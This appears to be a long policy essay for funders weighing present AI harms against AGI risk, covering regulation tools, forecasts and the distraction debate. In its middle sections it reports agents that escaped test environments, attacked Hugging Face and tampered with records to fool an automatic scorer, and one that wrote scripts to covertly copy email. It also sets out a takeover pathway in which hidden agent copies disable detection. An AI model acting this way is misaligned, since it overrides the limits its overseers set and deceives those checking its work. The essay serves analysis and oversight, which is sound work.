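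If a gradual loss of control over AI could lead to catastrophe, some public-interest work would also be work on existential risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) considers how to manage such a loss of control. Regulators would find it hard to act early, because the cause is AI that is good at many tasks, which most people want. They would have to act later, by managing how AI enters society and making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs. Unions and welfare campaigners already do this kind of work. A union that bargained over automation under Humanity AI's labour area would, whether or not it used the term, be reducing an existential risk.

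The argument doesn't cover every present harm, and Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications. Cyberattacks or mass unemployment could plausibly weaken a whole society, but it is harder to see how a mistake in one tenant's report could. A foundation that paid for work on present harms only because they might accumulate would have to move money from protecting tenants to protecting power grids.

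### Policy tools that serve both aims

Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that dealing with either kind of risk requires governments to oversee AI at every stage, from design to changes after release. Legislators can amend an existing law on present harms to cover new dangers more easily than they can write a new one. Warnings about catastrophe may also win support for regulation from politicians who would not act on privacy or discrimination.

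Their example is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave before the public uses it. The same testers can find out whether a model produces abusive text, how easily people can manipulate it, and how much dangerous information it contains.

Incident reporting also suits both aims. A public office could use the same legal powers to collect reports about a benefits system that wrongly cut off families and an AI agent that escaped from its test environment. But legislators would have to decide how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. A threshold of several deaths would exclude the benefits case, while a very low one might bring in more reports than the office's staff could read.

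Such an office would miss some harms altogether. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) is about harm that builds up through everyday use of AI, often without any single event that clearly breaks a rule. Researchers would have to follow the same users for years to find such harm.

Auditors of hiring software and auditors of the most capable models use different methods, but both need access to the system, independence from the company and some way to make the company respond. A foundation that funded a campaign to secure all three would help both groups.

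Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, works best for medium-sized harms. A tenant's loss may be too small for a lawyer to take the case, unless many tenants sue together. After a catastrophe, damages could far exceed the company's assets, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Requiring developers to buy insurance could help with large accidents, because insurers would want to check a company's precautions before covering it. Tokson and colleagues hope that liability for ordinary products, such as self-driving cars, will make companies test all their models more carefully. This seems plausible, but it is an indirect way to prevent a catastrophe.

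Whistleblower protection depends least on the type of harm, because employees can speak up before anything has happened. The wording still matters, since a law that protected only reports of illegal conduct would cover an engineer who exposed illegal discrimination but might not cover one who warned of a danger that no law yet addressed.

Many tools serve only one aim. Treaty inspections and controls on advanced chips would not help a man imprisoned because of a false facial recognition match. A ban on police use of the software would help him but do little to prevent a loss of control over AGI. Kasirzadeh proposes separate systems for her two types of risk: central international control of the most advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons, and a network of regulators in different sectors who would share data and watch for harms that build up. If a foundation funded only tools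 that serve both aims, it would support neither the treaty inspections nor the facial recognition ban.

### Funders with a mixed scope

A few funders have put both kinds of risk within their scope. In 2023, Omidyar Network named bias and bioweapons in a single list of harms. It promised to fund new ways to assess AI's effects and training for civil-society groups to audit AI systems. It also called for laws that establish liability and prevent severe harms. It believed society had only two or three years before the models became too sophisticated to inspect, a period that is now ending. Its early grant to Humane Intelligence, which audits AI systems, could in principle help address both kinds of risk.

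The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which belongs to the other group of donors, added tracks on freedom and fairness to its main funding round for 2026. It expected to give $14 million to $28 million in the round, all from Jaan Tallinn, and set aside two-sevenths of the money for the two tracks.

The fund asked for freedom-track projects that protect free speech, privacy, freedom of association, and the right of territories to regulate technology in their own ways. It asked for fairness-track projects that help most of the world's people to share in AI's benefits, resist monopolies in advanced AI and widen representation in decisions about it. It also mentioned unfair discrimination as a source of needless conflict and abuses of power. A digital-rights group could apply to either track without mentioning extinction. Assessors could consider each application in all three tracks, so choosing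 the wrong one did not rule an applicant out.

Coefficient Giving's 2026 call on global health covers effects that public-interest groups already care about, but assumes much more capable AI. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity*, a notice for the university's researchers, says that Coefficient Giving expected to spend $10 million to $30 million, with grants ranging from below $100,000 to above $1 million, and accepted applications until 21 August. It asked for work on how poor countries can adapt when AI disrupts employment, how new medicines can reach people who usually miss out, and how health donors should change their priorities. It did not want to fund new AI tools for particular health problems. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, the call is long-term on capabilities and near-term on much else, so it isn't an ordinary call about present harms, even with Mousa's exclusion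 of catastrophic risk.

These amounts are small compared with what the same donors spend on their main concerns. Even at $30 million, the health call would be less than 3% of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety and security this year.

### Problems with a wide scope

In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas suggest that the two sides use an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from law for an agreement between people who support the same action for different reasons. For example, a civil-rights lawyer and a person who fears extinction could both support a law on audits.

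Suppose the law passes and the new agency can hire ten inspectors. The lawyer would send them to police forces and welfare offices, and the other campaigner would send them to the few companies with the most capable models. They never agreed on why they wanted audits, so they have no shared way to settle this. A foundation that funds work on both kinds of risk has the same difficulty when it decides how to spend its last $400,000. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that a preference for well-understood problems conflicts with a preference for extreme ones. Clearer terms help people see this conflict, but people still have to choose between the two preferences.

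Safeguards can also work against each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) favours cooperation on shared problems but gives several examples of such conflicts. Methods that reduce toxic speech from language models have made the models less fair to marginalised groups. People who fear misuse often want developers to release models in stages, while people who fear concentrated power want open models that anyone can afford to run. The paper treats this as a disagreement about how much central control over AI is justified. A foundation could fund both positions, but its grantees might then oppose each other over the same bill.

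A wide scope also requires more knowledge. A 2023 article in Just Security, an online law journal, argues that different people are best placed to deal with different AI risks. A foundation with a mixed scope would therefore need several kinds of assessor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave each special track three assessors of its own, but a small foundation may not be able to afford this.

A funder may also find few applicants who know both AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that about 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. But they sorted papers by keywords, and about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from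 both fields, so a funder may have more people to approach than it appears.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used an AI model to classify 3,536 papers and checked some of the results themselves. They classed only 59 as seriously trying to connect the problems of AI safety and AI ethics, and 95.4% as disengaged. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a paper with a low score may simply be about something else. Among those 59, 13 of the 38 safety papers discussed public oversight with real legal powers, but only one of the 21 ethics papers did. Audits and incident reporting are therefore common ground for the two fields, though ethics researchers have barely started to use them.

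An organisation can reject the division between present and future risks and still specialise. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says that the group, which campaigns on the effects of algorithms, takes long-term risks seriously but doesn't want AGI to be the only focus. The group still works on present and near-future problems. This is a sensible position for a group with limited staff, and a foundation could take it too.

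The last objection concerns language. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people who warn about existential risk ignore years of earlier criticism of AI and are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that one side may mention the other's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing its own work. The side with more money is likely to set the terms. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than ten times as much to AI safety and security this year as Humanity AI's members have pledged per year on average.

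Kasirzadeh wants to unite the two sides, but her theory could lead donors to value work on bias mainly as a way to prevent a collapse. A biased program that rejects a woman for a job treats her unjustly, whether or not it makes civilisation more fragile. If donors took that view, the woman's lawyers would have to present her case as a matter of global security to get a grant.

Concern about AGI can also disappear into a broader vocabulary, as it did in Harris's London speech about the "full spectrum" of AI risk.

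## Whether AGI risk is still speculative

People who call AGI risk "speculative" can mean that nothing like it has ever happened, that nobody can give it a reliable probability, or that experts have no accepted account of how it would come about. A danger can be speculative in one of these senses but not another. Before July 1945 nobody had seen an atomic explosion, but physicists could explain how one would work. Doctors knew that smokers got lung cancer far more often than nonsmokers long before biologists learned how smoke damages cells.

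A foundation that left out AGI risk for being speculative would have to decide whether it meant a lack of evidence on past cases, probabilities or causes, because these now differ. Evidence of past cases grew a great deal in 2026, while evidence on probabilities and causes changed much less.

### Past cases

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that work through long tasks on their own, and tried to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. It later let two employees of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and a researcher from Redwood Research study the results at its offices for six days.

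METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a test in which about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. A mistake in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and those agents looked for ways to get a pass anyway. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but still joined it.

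In September the United Nations' scientific panel on AI described loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*. The July incident fits part of this description. The agents ignored the limits OpenAI had set, and the company noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, but it could still stop them once it knew. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, and that similar events could easily happen in financial markets.

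There have been many smaller cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has counted 44 incidents in which the large companies' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists break-ins at three companies by one of Google's Gemini models and at three organisations by Anthropic's Claude models. In both cases a mistake in the test set-up had given the models internet access.

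The British government's AI Security Institute pays for the Loss of Control Observatory, which has tracked public reports of such behaviour since November. It logged more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). But the observatory relies on posts on X, so its count also depends on how many people use agents and how much they post about them. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, which may have prompted more people to post.

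The institute's own tests are better evidence. It tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's safeguards against hacking switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of the runs, although nobody had asked it to, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. All the attacks were simulated, and ordinary users cannot switch off the safeguards.

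The companies took the incidents seriously enough to stop some of their work. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI announced a wider pause on training its most capable models and letting them use tools. The Associated Press connected this pause to agents that had probed American government websites. A company that pauses loses time to its competitors, so a pause is better evidence of concern than a warning. But the companies were reacting to agents that got past security controls, and they could still stop their own systems.

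### What the incidents leave open

None of these systems was an AGI, and none came close to causing a catastrophe. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models were "operating under reduced safeguards" during the tests. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The Redwood researcher Greenblatt writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They did tamper with records of their own work, but to fool the automatic scorer.

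The agents therefore broke rules to pass a test, as the Tetris program did when it paused the game forever, but on a far larger scale and with real victims. The investigators found no sign that the agents sought power for its own sake. However, the investigators studied mostly one week, had to use unreliable AI agents to read much of the material, and did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

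The sceptics' best point comes from *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay by two writers who have spent much of their careers arguing against environmental predictions of doom. They write that every high-profile incident involved models in tests designed to push them to their limits, and compare these to test flights, which engineers use to find out how an aircraft fails. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models with reasonable safeguards. The observatory's reports come from ordinary users rather than tests, but posts on X are weak evidence of what went wrong.

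Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. This makes the comparison with test flights less reassuring, because test flights are closely monitored.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among the best-known critics of predictions of AI catastrophe, and the incidents changed some of their views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a model's release. But they think one of their main predictions held up, because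 the agents' behaviour came to light while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, which gave society time to react.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, draws nearly the opposite lesson. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the small-scale cheating known six months earlier. She isn't sure there will be another warning as clear, because future agents could cover their tracks better and companies could hide the problem.

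A foundation can wait for small failures and then pay for a response if Kapoor and Narayanan are right, but if Cotra is right, a foundation that waits may never see a clearer case than this one. Outsiders have learned of every incident counted so far, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan, but the count would leave out any incidents that stayed hidden.

A foundation could at least decide in advance which events would change its mind. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has published a scale of warning levels from normal operation at Level 0 to a "fundamental compromise of control mechanisms" at Level 5. According to its paper *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the institute also ran exercises in 2025 around an imagined loss of control at a leading AI company, which showed that existing ways to monitor and respond to such an event lagged well behind what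 the models could do. With such a scale, a foundation could agree to review its scope when events reached a particular level, instead of debating each news story.

### Probability

The incidents do not show how likely a catastrophe is. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, a September column in The Indian Express, cites his figure and replies that nobody can calculate such a probability from evidence, because the AI in question has not been built.

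Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument at length in 2024 in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, considers how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can predict car accidents from records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI to be used this way. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones happen. They can also estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Similar attempts for AGI depend on weak assumptions, such as that AGI would need about as many computations as a human brain. Even a good estimate of the computing power needed would not show whether people would lose control of AGI.

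What remains is personal judgement, which varies enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament over several months in which AI experts and "superforecasters" tried to persuade one another. Superforecasters are people with training in forecasting and a strong record. The participants gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

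| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that policymakers cannot rely on track records to decide whose forecasts of rare events to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Rare events hardly affect the average score, so under a common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first forecaster was better. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure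 has a reason to choose a higher number.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the people who make these forecasts tend to worry about AI already. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and many forecasters belong to communities where extinction is a common topic. Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to discuss why the estimates might be too low, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their numbers.

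Hickman's *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) defends using probabilities for rare or unique events, including in policy. Hickman works for Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate forecasts, so she has a professional interest in forecasting. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay made a more damaging objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, the reader wrote, then Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would raise it. This seems right, because their argument undermines confident predictions of safety as well as of doom.

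Another reader pointed out that the probability of extinction depends on what people do to prevent it. An astronomer can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming nobody will try to deflect one. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable as part of ordinary business. A foundation has the same problem when it works out the expected value of a grant. It needs to know the risk without the grant, and a forecaster's 3% may already account for the work of many other donors.

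Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on estimates of AGI risk, but accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A foundation is a private decision maker, so it may spend its own money on its staff's best guess. If it pays a group to campaign for a law that restricts AI, however, it is asking a government to act on that guess, so the objection applies indirectly to the grant.

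### When AGI might arrive

Narayanan and Kapoor are less sceptical of forecasts about when AI will reach a particular ability, if the question is precise. In 2024 a Metaculus forecast put the probability that machines would match human intelligence before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought policymakers could learn little from it, because the question defined intelligence as performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

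The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter definition. An AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May the institute asked its panel how likely it was that most panel members would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

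People often quote the 2050 date without the 80%. Multiplying the 80% by the chance given for each date puts the overall chance at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The panel is also forecasting what its own members will agree on, which is not quite the same as forecasting AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute revised its first report on the panel after a critic who writes as titotal showed that it had misframed a question of this kind.

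Other forecasts are earlier. A July 2026 copy of Metaculus's question list gives August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system, both on easier definitions than the panel's. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicts when a company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier and reported a better evidence base. Definitions therefore explain much of the gap between 2028 and 2050, though some of it is real disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's first-year forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Nearly all the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about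 imminent superintelligence.

The panel's short-run forecasts seem too cautious. In the same spring survey, experts predicted the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Experts had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society since the previous summer. Neither fact shows that AGI is close, since an AI model that can complete a three-hour software task may still be poor at most jobs.

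### What the spread means for a grant

A foundation should consider the forecast dates for AGI separately from the extinction estimates, because AGI could arrive in 2032 without causing a catastrophe or arrive in 2065 and cause one. The date mainly affects which grants would produce results in time. If a regulator takes ten years to become competent, then by the panel's figures a foundation would have roughly a four in five chance of finishing before AGI, even if it started late and finished in 2039. By the Metaculus dates, it might not finish in time.

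A foundation that judged a grant by expected value would value it 48 times as highly using the 12% probability of harm from the more worried AI experts as it would using the 0.25% from the less worried ones. If the grant would be worth making even at 0.25%, the foundation does not need to settle who is right. If it is worth making only at 12%, the foundation is relying on an estimate that nobody can check, and it should want a reason to prefer that estimate besides the size of the possible loss.

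Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that governments choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways agreed but added that the policies should also help if the risk is high. A rule that does a little good in every case might be useless against the one danger that would kill everyone. For example, a grant for auditors who can inspect any AI system would easily pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test, but a donor who feared AGI would still have to ask whether those auditors could do anything about a system that hid its behaviour.

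### An account of how it would happen

People don't agree on how AGI would lead to a catastrophe. They do agree on how an asteroid impact would, through dust, darkness and failed harvests, even when they disagree about how much to spend on preventing one. But some steps in the usual account of AGI risk have more support than they had a year ago.

The best-supported step in the argument for AGI risk is that training can teach an AI system to break rules. Writers in Breakthrough Journal, who dismiss talk of machines with wills of their own, attribute the Hugging Face attack to models that cheated during training and were rewarded for it because nobody noticed. OpenAI reached a compatible conclusion, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The company traced the behaviour to more than two months before the attack and blamed a failure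 of alignment as much as one of security. Since sceptics and a developer give much the same explanation, it is reasonable to stop calling this step speculative.

Developers cannot always explain what their systems do, though. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, the company is uncertain of the cause but thinks it may lie in how it trained models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. If so, training meant to make the agent safer produced the dangerous behaviour.

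The later steps have much less support. Cotra describes how agents could go from cheating on tests to taking over an AI company. They would first run hidden copies of themselves on the company's computers, which she thinks the best agents could probably do within six months, and then disable the systems that might detect them. The company would hand more and more of its work to AI, including developing new models, until the hidden agents controlled it. By then, governments and armies would depend on the same models.

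Each step sounds possible, but each needs people to keep making a mistake. The company has to keep supplying computing power, fail to check, and hand over its own research. Readers of her post asked why OpenAI could not have run the tests on computers with no internet connection. Its staff are more likely to do so after July, although they already had good reason to be careful.

Much also depends on what happens once AI can do AI research. If each model quickly built a better one, people would have little time to notice a problem. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters to find out where they disagreed about this. Some researchers expect automated research to transform the economy and others are sceptical, and a survey of 18 people is too small to show who is right.

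Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual account more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools that people control, rather than to something like a separate species. They argue that organisations take a long time to adopt new technology, so society has time to adapt. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that slow early effects do not show that a technology will stay ordinary. The 2026 incidents partly support each side. Agents became dangerous hackers faster than Narayanan and Kapoor had expected, and this happened inside a company's laboratory, where slow adoption by the rest of society was no protection. But the harm was small, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe known methods of control would have prevented it.

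They now suggest treating hacking, biological weapons and military AI as separate problems and building defences against each. In their view, people who treat rogue agents as inherently catastrophic assume an endless list of further dangers without showing how any of them would happen. The Breakthrough Journal writers make the same complaint about a 2025 RAND Corporation study that looked for ways AI could cause extinction. By their account, the study ruled out nuclear war as a cause of extinction because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to do so. They ask why an AI able to take over factories on that scale could not also make more warheads. That is a fair question about this scenario, but it also shows how little the argument over extinction has to do with the harm of nuclear war itself, which they themselves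 estimate could kill hundreds of millions of people.

### The same tests for present harms

Some present harms pass all three tests easily. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for theft after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driver's licence photograph to a shop's security video. NIST, the American standards agency, had tested 189 facial recognition algorithms the year before, and many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. There are victims, the error rates are known for particular products, and nobody disputes how a false match leads to a wrongful arrest.

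AI's effect on young workers' jobs is less clear. In August 2026 the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their "Canaries" research and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They do not see a general loss of work, and their title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. Critics dispute how much of the gap AI caused. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both would have hurt young programmers in particular, whether or not AI could do their work.

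The size and cause of this present harm are both disputed. Young people are certainly finding it harder to get these jobs, but a foundation that paid for a campaign against AI in entry-level hiring might be fighting the wrong cause. Jotwell, a journal of reviews by legal scholars, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on here-and-now harms, among which it lists labour displacement and deepfakes. The Stanford figures show that a here-and-now harm can still be poorly understood.

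Some claims about catastrophic risk have also been tested. Many people fear that chatbots will help beginners make biological weapons. A randomised trial published in February 2026 measured whether AI models helped novices with laboratory work in biology, and found no statistically significant improvement. This is evidence against the simplest version of the fear, but the trial used models from mid-2025 and could have missed a modest effect. It also provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with the same help.

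The table applies the three tests to five harms.

| Harm | Past cases | Size or probability | Account of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrest after a false face match | Yes | Error rates measured for many products | Accepted |
| Fewer jobs for young workers because of AI | A gap in employment | Disputed | Disputed |
| AI help for a beginner who wants a biological weapon | No known attack | No significant uplift in a trial of 2025 models | Plausible, but the trial gives it little support |
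| AI agents that escape their tests | Several in 2026 | Measured only in simulations | Largely accepted |
| Loss of control over AGI | None | Guesses that differ a hundredfold | Disputed |

A foundation that funded work only on harms with past cases, a known size and an accepted cause would keep the work on facial recognition but drop the campaign on young people's jobs and the work on AGI. If it kept the jobs campaign because the harm might be large and someone ought to look into it, the same reason would apply to work on AGI.

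The two still differ because economists get new employment figures every month and will probably know much more in a few years about how far AI is to blame for job losses. No similar data will accumulate for AGI catastrophes, so a foundation that wants to learn from its mistakes can reasonably be more willing to back the uncertain claim about jobs. The escaped agents are closer to the jobs case than to AGI, since researchers can count incidents, repeat tests and compare successive models.

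Funders can also pay for research to reduce the uncertainty. The Institute for Humane Studies (IHS), an American organisation that supports academics, invites scholars to examine the social, political and economic mechanisms behind claims about AI risk. In *Debating AI Existential Risk*, IHS calls these mechanisms "under-interrogated" and asks for work from the social sciences and humanities. Most of its grants for this work are $5,000 or less. The $400,000 that each of the three invented applicants wanted would fund 80 grants of $5,000. These would not produce a reliable probability of extinction, but some of the scholars might show that a step in Cotra's sequence could not happen, or that it already had.

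## Whether concern about AGI takes attention from present harms

A foundation could accept that AGI risk deserves study and still refuse to fund it, on the grounds that such work draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. The best-known version is a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, published a few weeks after the statement on extinction. In the headline, the editors urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024), they compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. They also thought the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

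If concern about AGI distracts from present harms, those harms get less attention than they would if people worried less about AGI. This could be true even if attention to a present harm such as biased software had doubled since 2023.

The claim that concern about AGI takes attention from present harms could refer to public concern, press coverage, lawmakers' time or money. Critics tend to move between these, though one can change without the others. Scientific American complained that companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention". A committee of the British House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League warned in October 2023 that legislative attention and resources would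 shift. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* suggests that attention could shift because it is limited and people take cues from one another about where to direct it.

"Distraction" also implies that the thing getting the attention deserves it less. Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, disputes this, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to warrant concern. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he thinks a technology that might kill everyone should be at least that safe. He also argues that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger with such certainty. If he is right, some loss of attention to smaller harms might be justified. But a foundation that feels a special duty to people harmed now would still want to know whether those people lose anything.

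### Public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the claim on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

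Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

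The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. A negative number would support the claim that existential concerns distract from these harms.

| What people rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
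|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

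A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses, and some would have looked true by luck. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05, and only the first row meets that standard. That result goes against the distraction claim, because people who read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm.

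The fall of 0.42 in the second study is the only result that favours the critics, and it narrowly misses the standard. The fall did not appear again in the third study, but that study was not an exact repeat. It had no British participants, and people rated every kind of outcome, whereas each person in the second study rated only one statement of each kind. The experiments give very little support to the claim that alarming headlines make people care less about bias.

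The experiments cannot rule out a slower effect from months of news coverage, because participants read five headlines once and answered straight away. By 2024 many people in the control group had probably already seen warnings about extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of a few more. Rating scales also let people rate every harm as serious, whereas a reader with ten minutes for the news has to choose what to read. That reader may pick an article about superintelligence over one about facial recognition without thinking facial recognition any less harmful.

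The experiments also did not test editors, legislators or donors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but treats questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

### Press coverage and searches

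*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news articles about AI risk concentrated on tangible effects on society, the opposite of what would be expected if newspapers had moved from present harms to AGI. Social, economic and environmental harms were the most common category. Deliberate misuse came second in the news and third in the academic papers used for comparison. Misinformation was also more prominent in the news than in the papers.

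This is good evidence that fear of AGI had not taken over the press, but it compares journalists with academics, not coverage before and after the warnings of 2023. The categories are also broad. "Misuse" can include bioterrorism as well as faked voices in phone calls, so some of the coverage in that category, which ranked second, may concern catastrophes.

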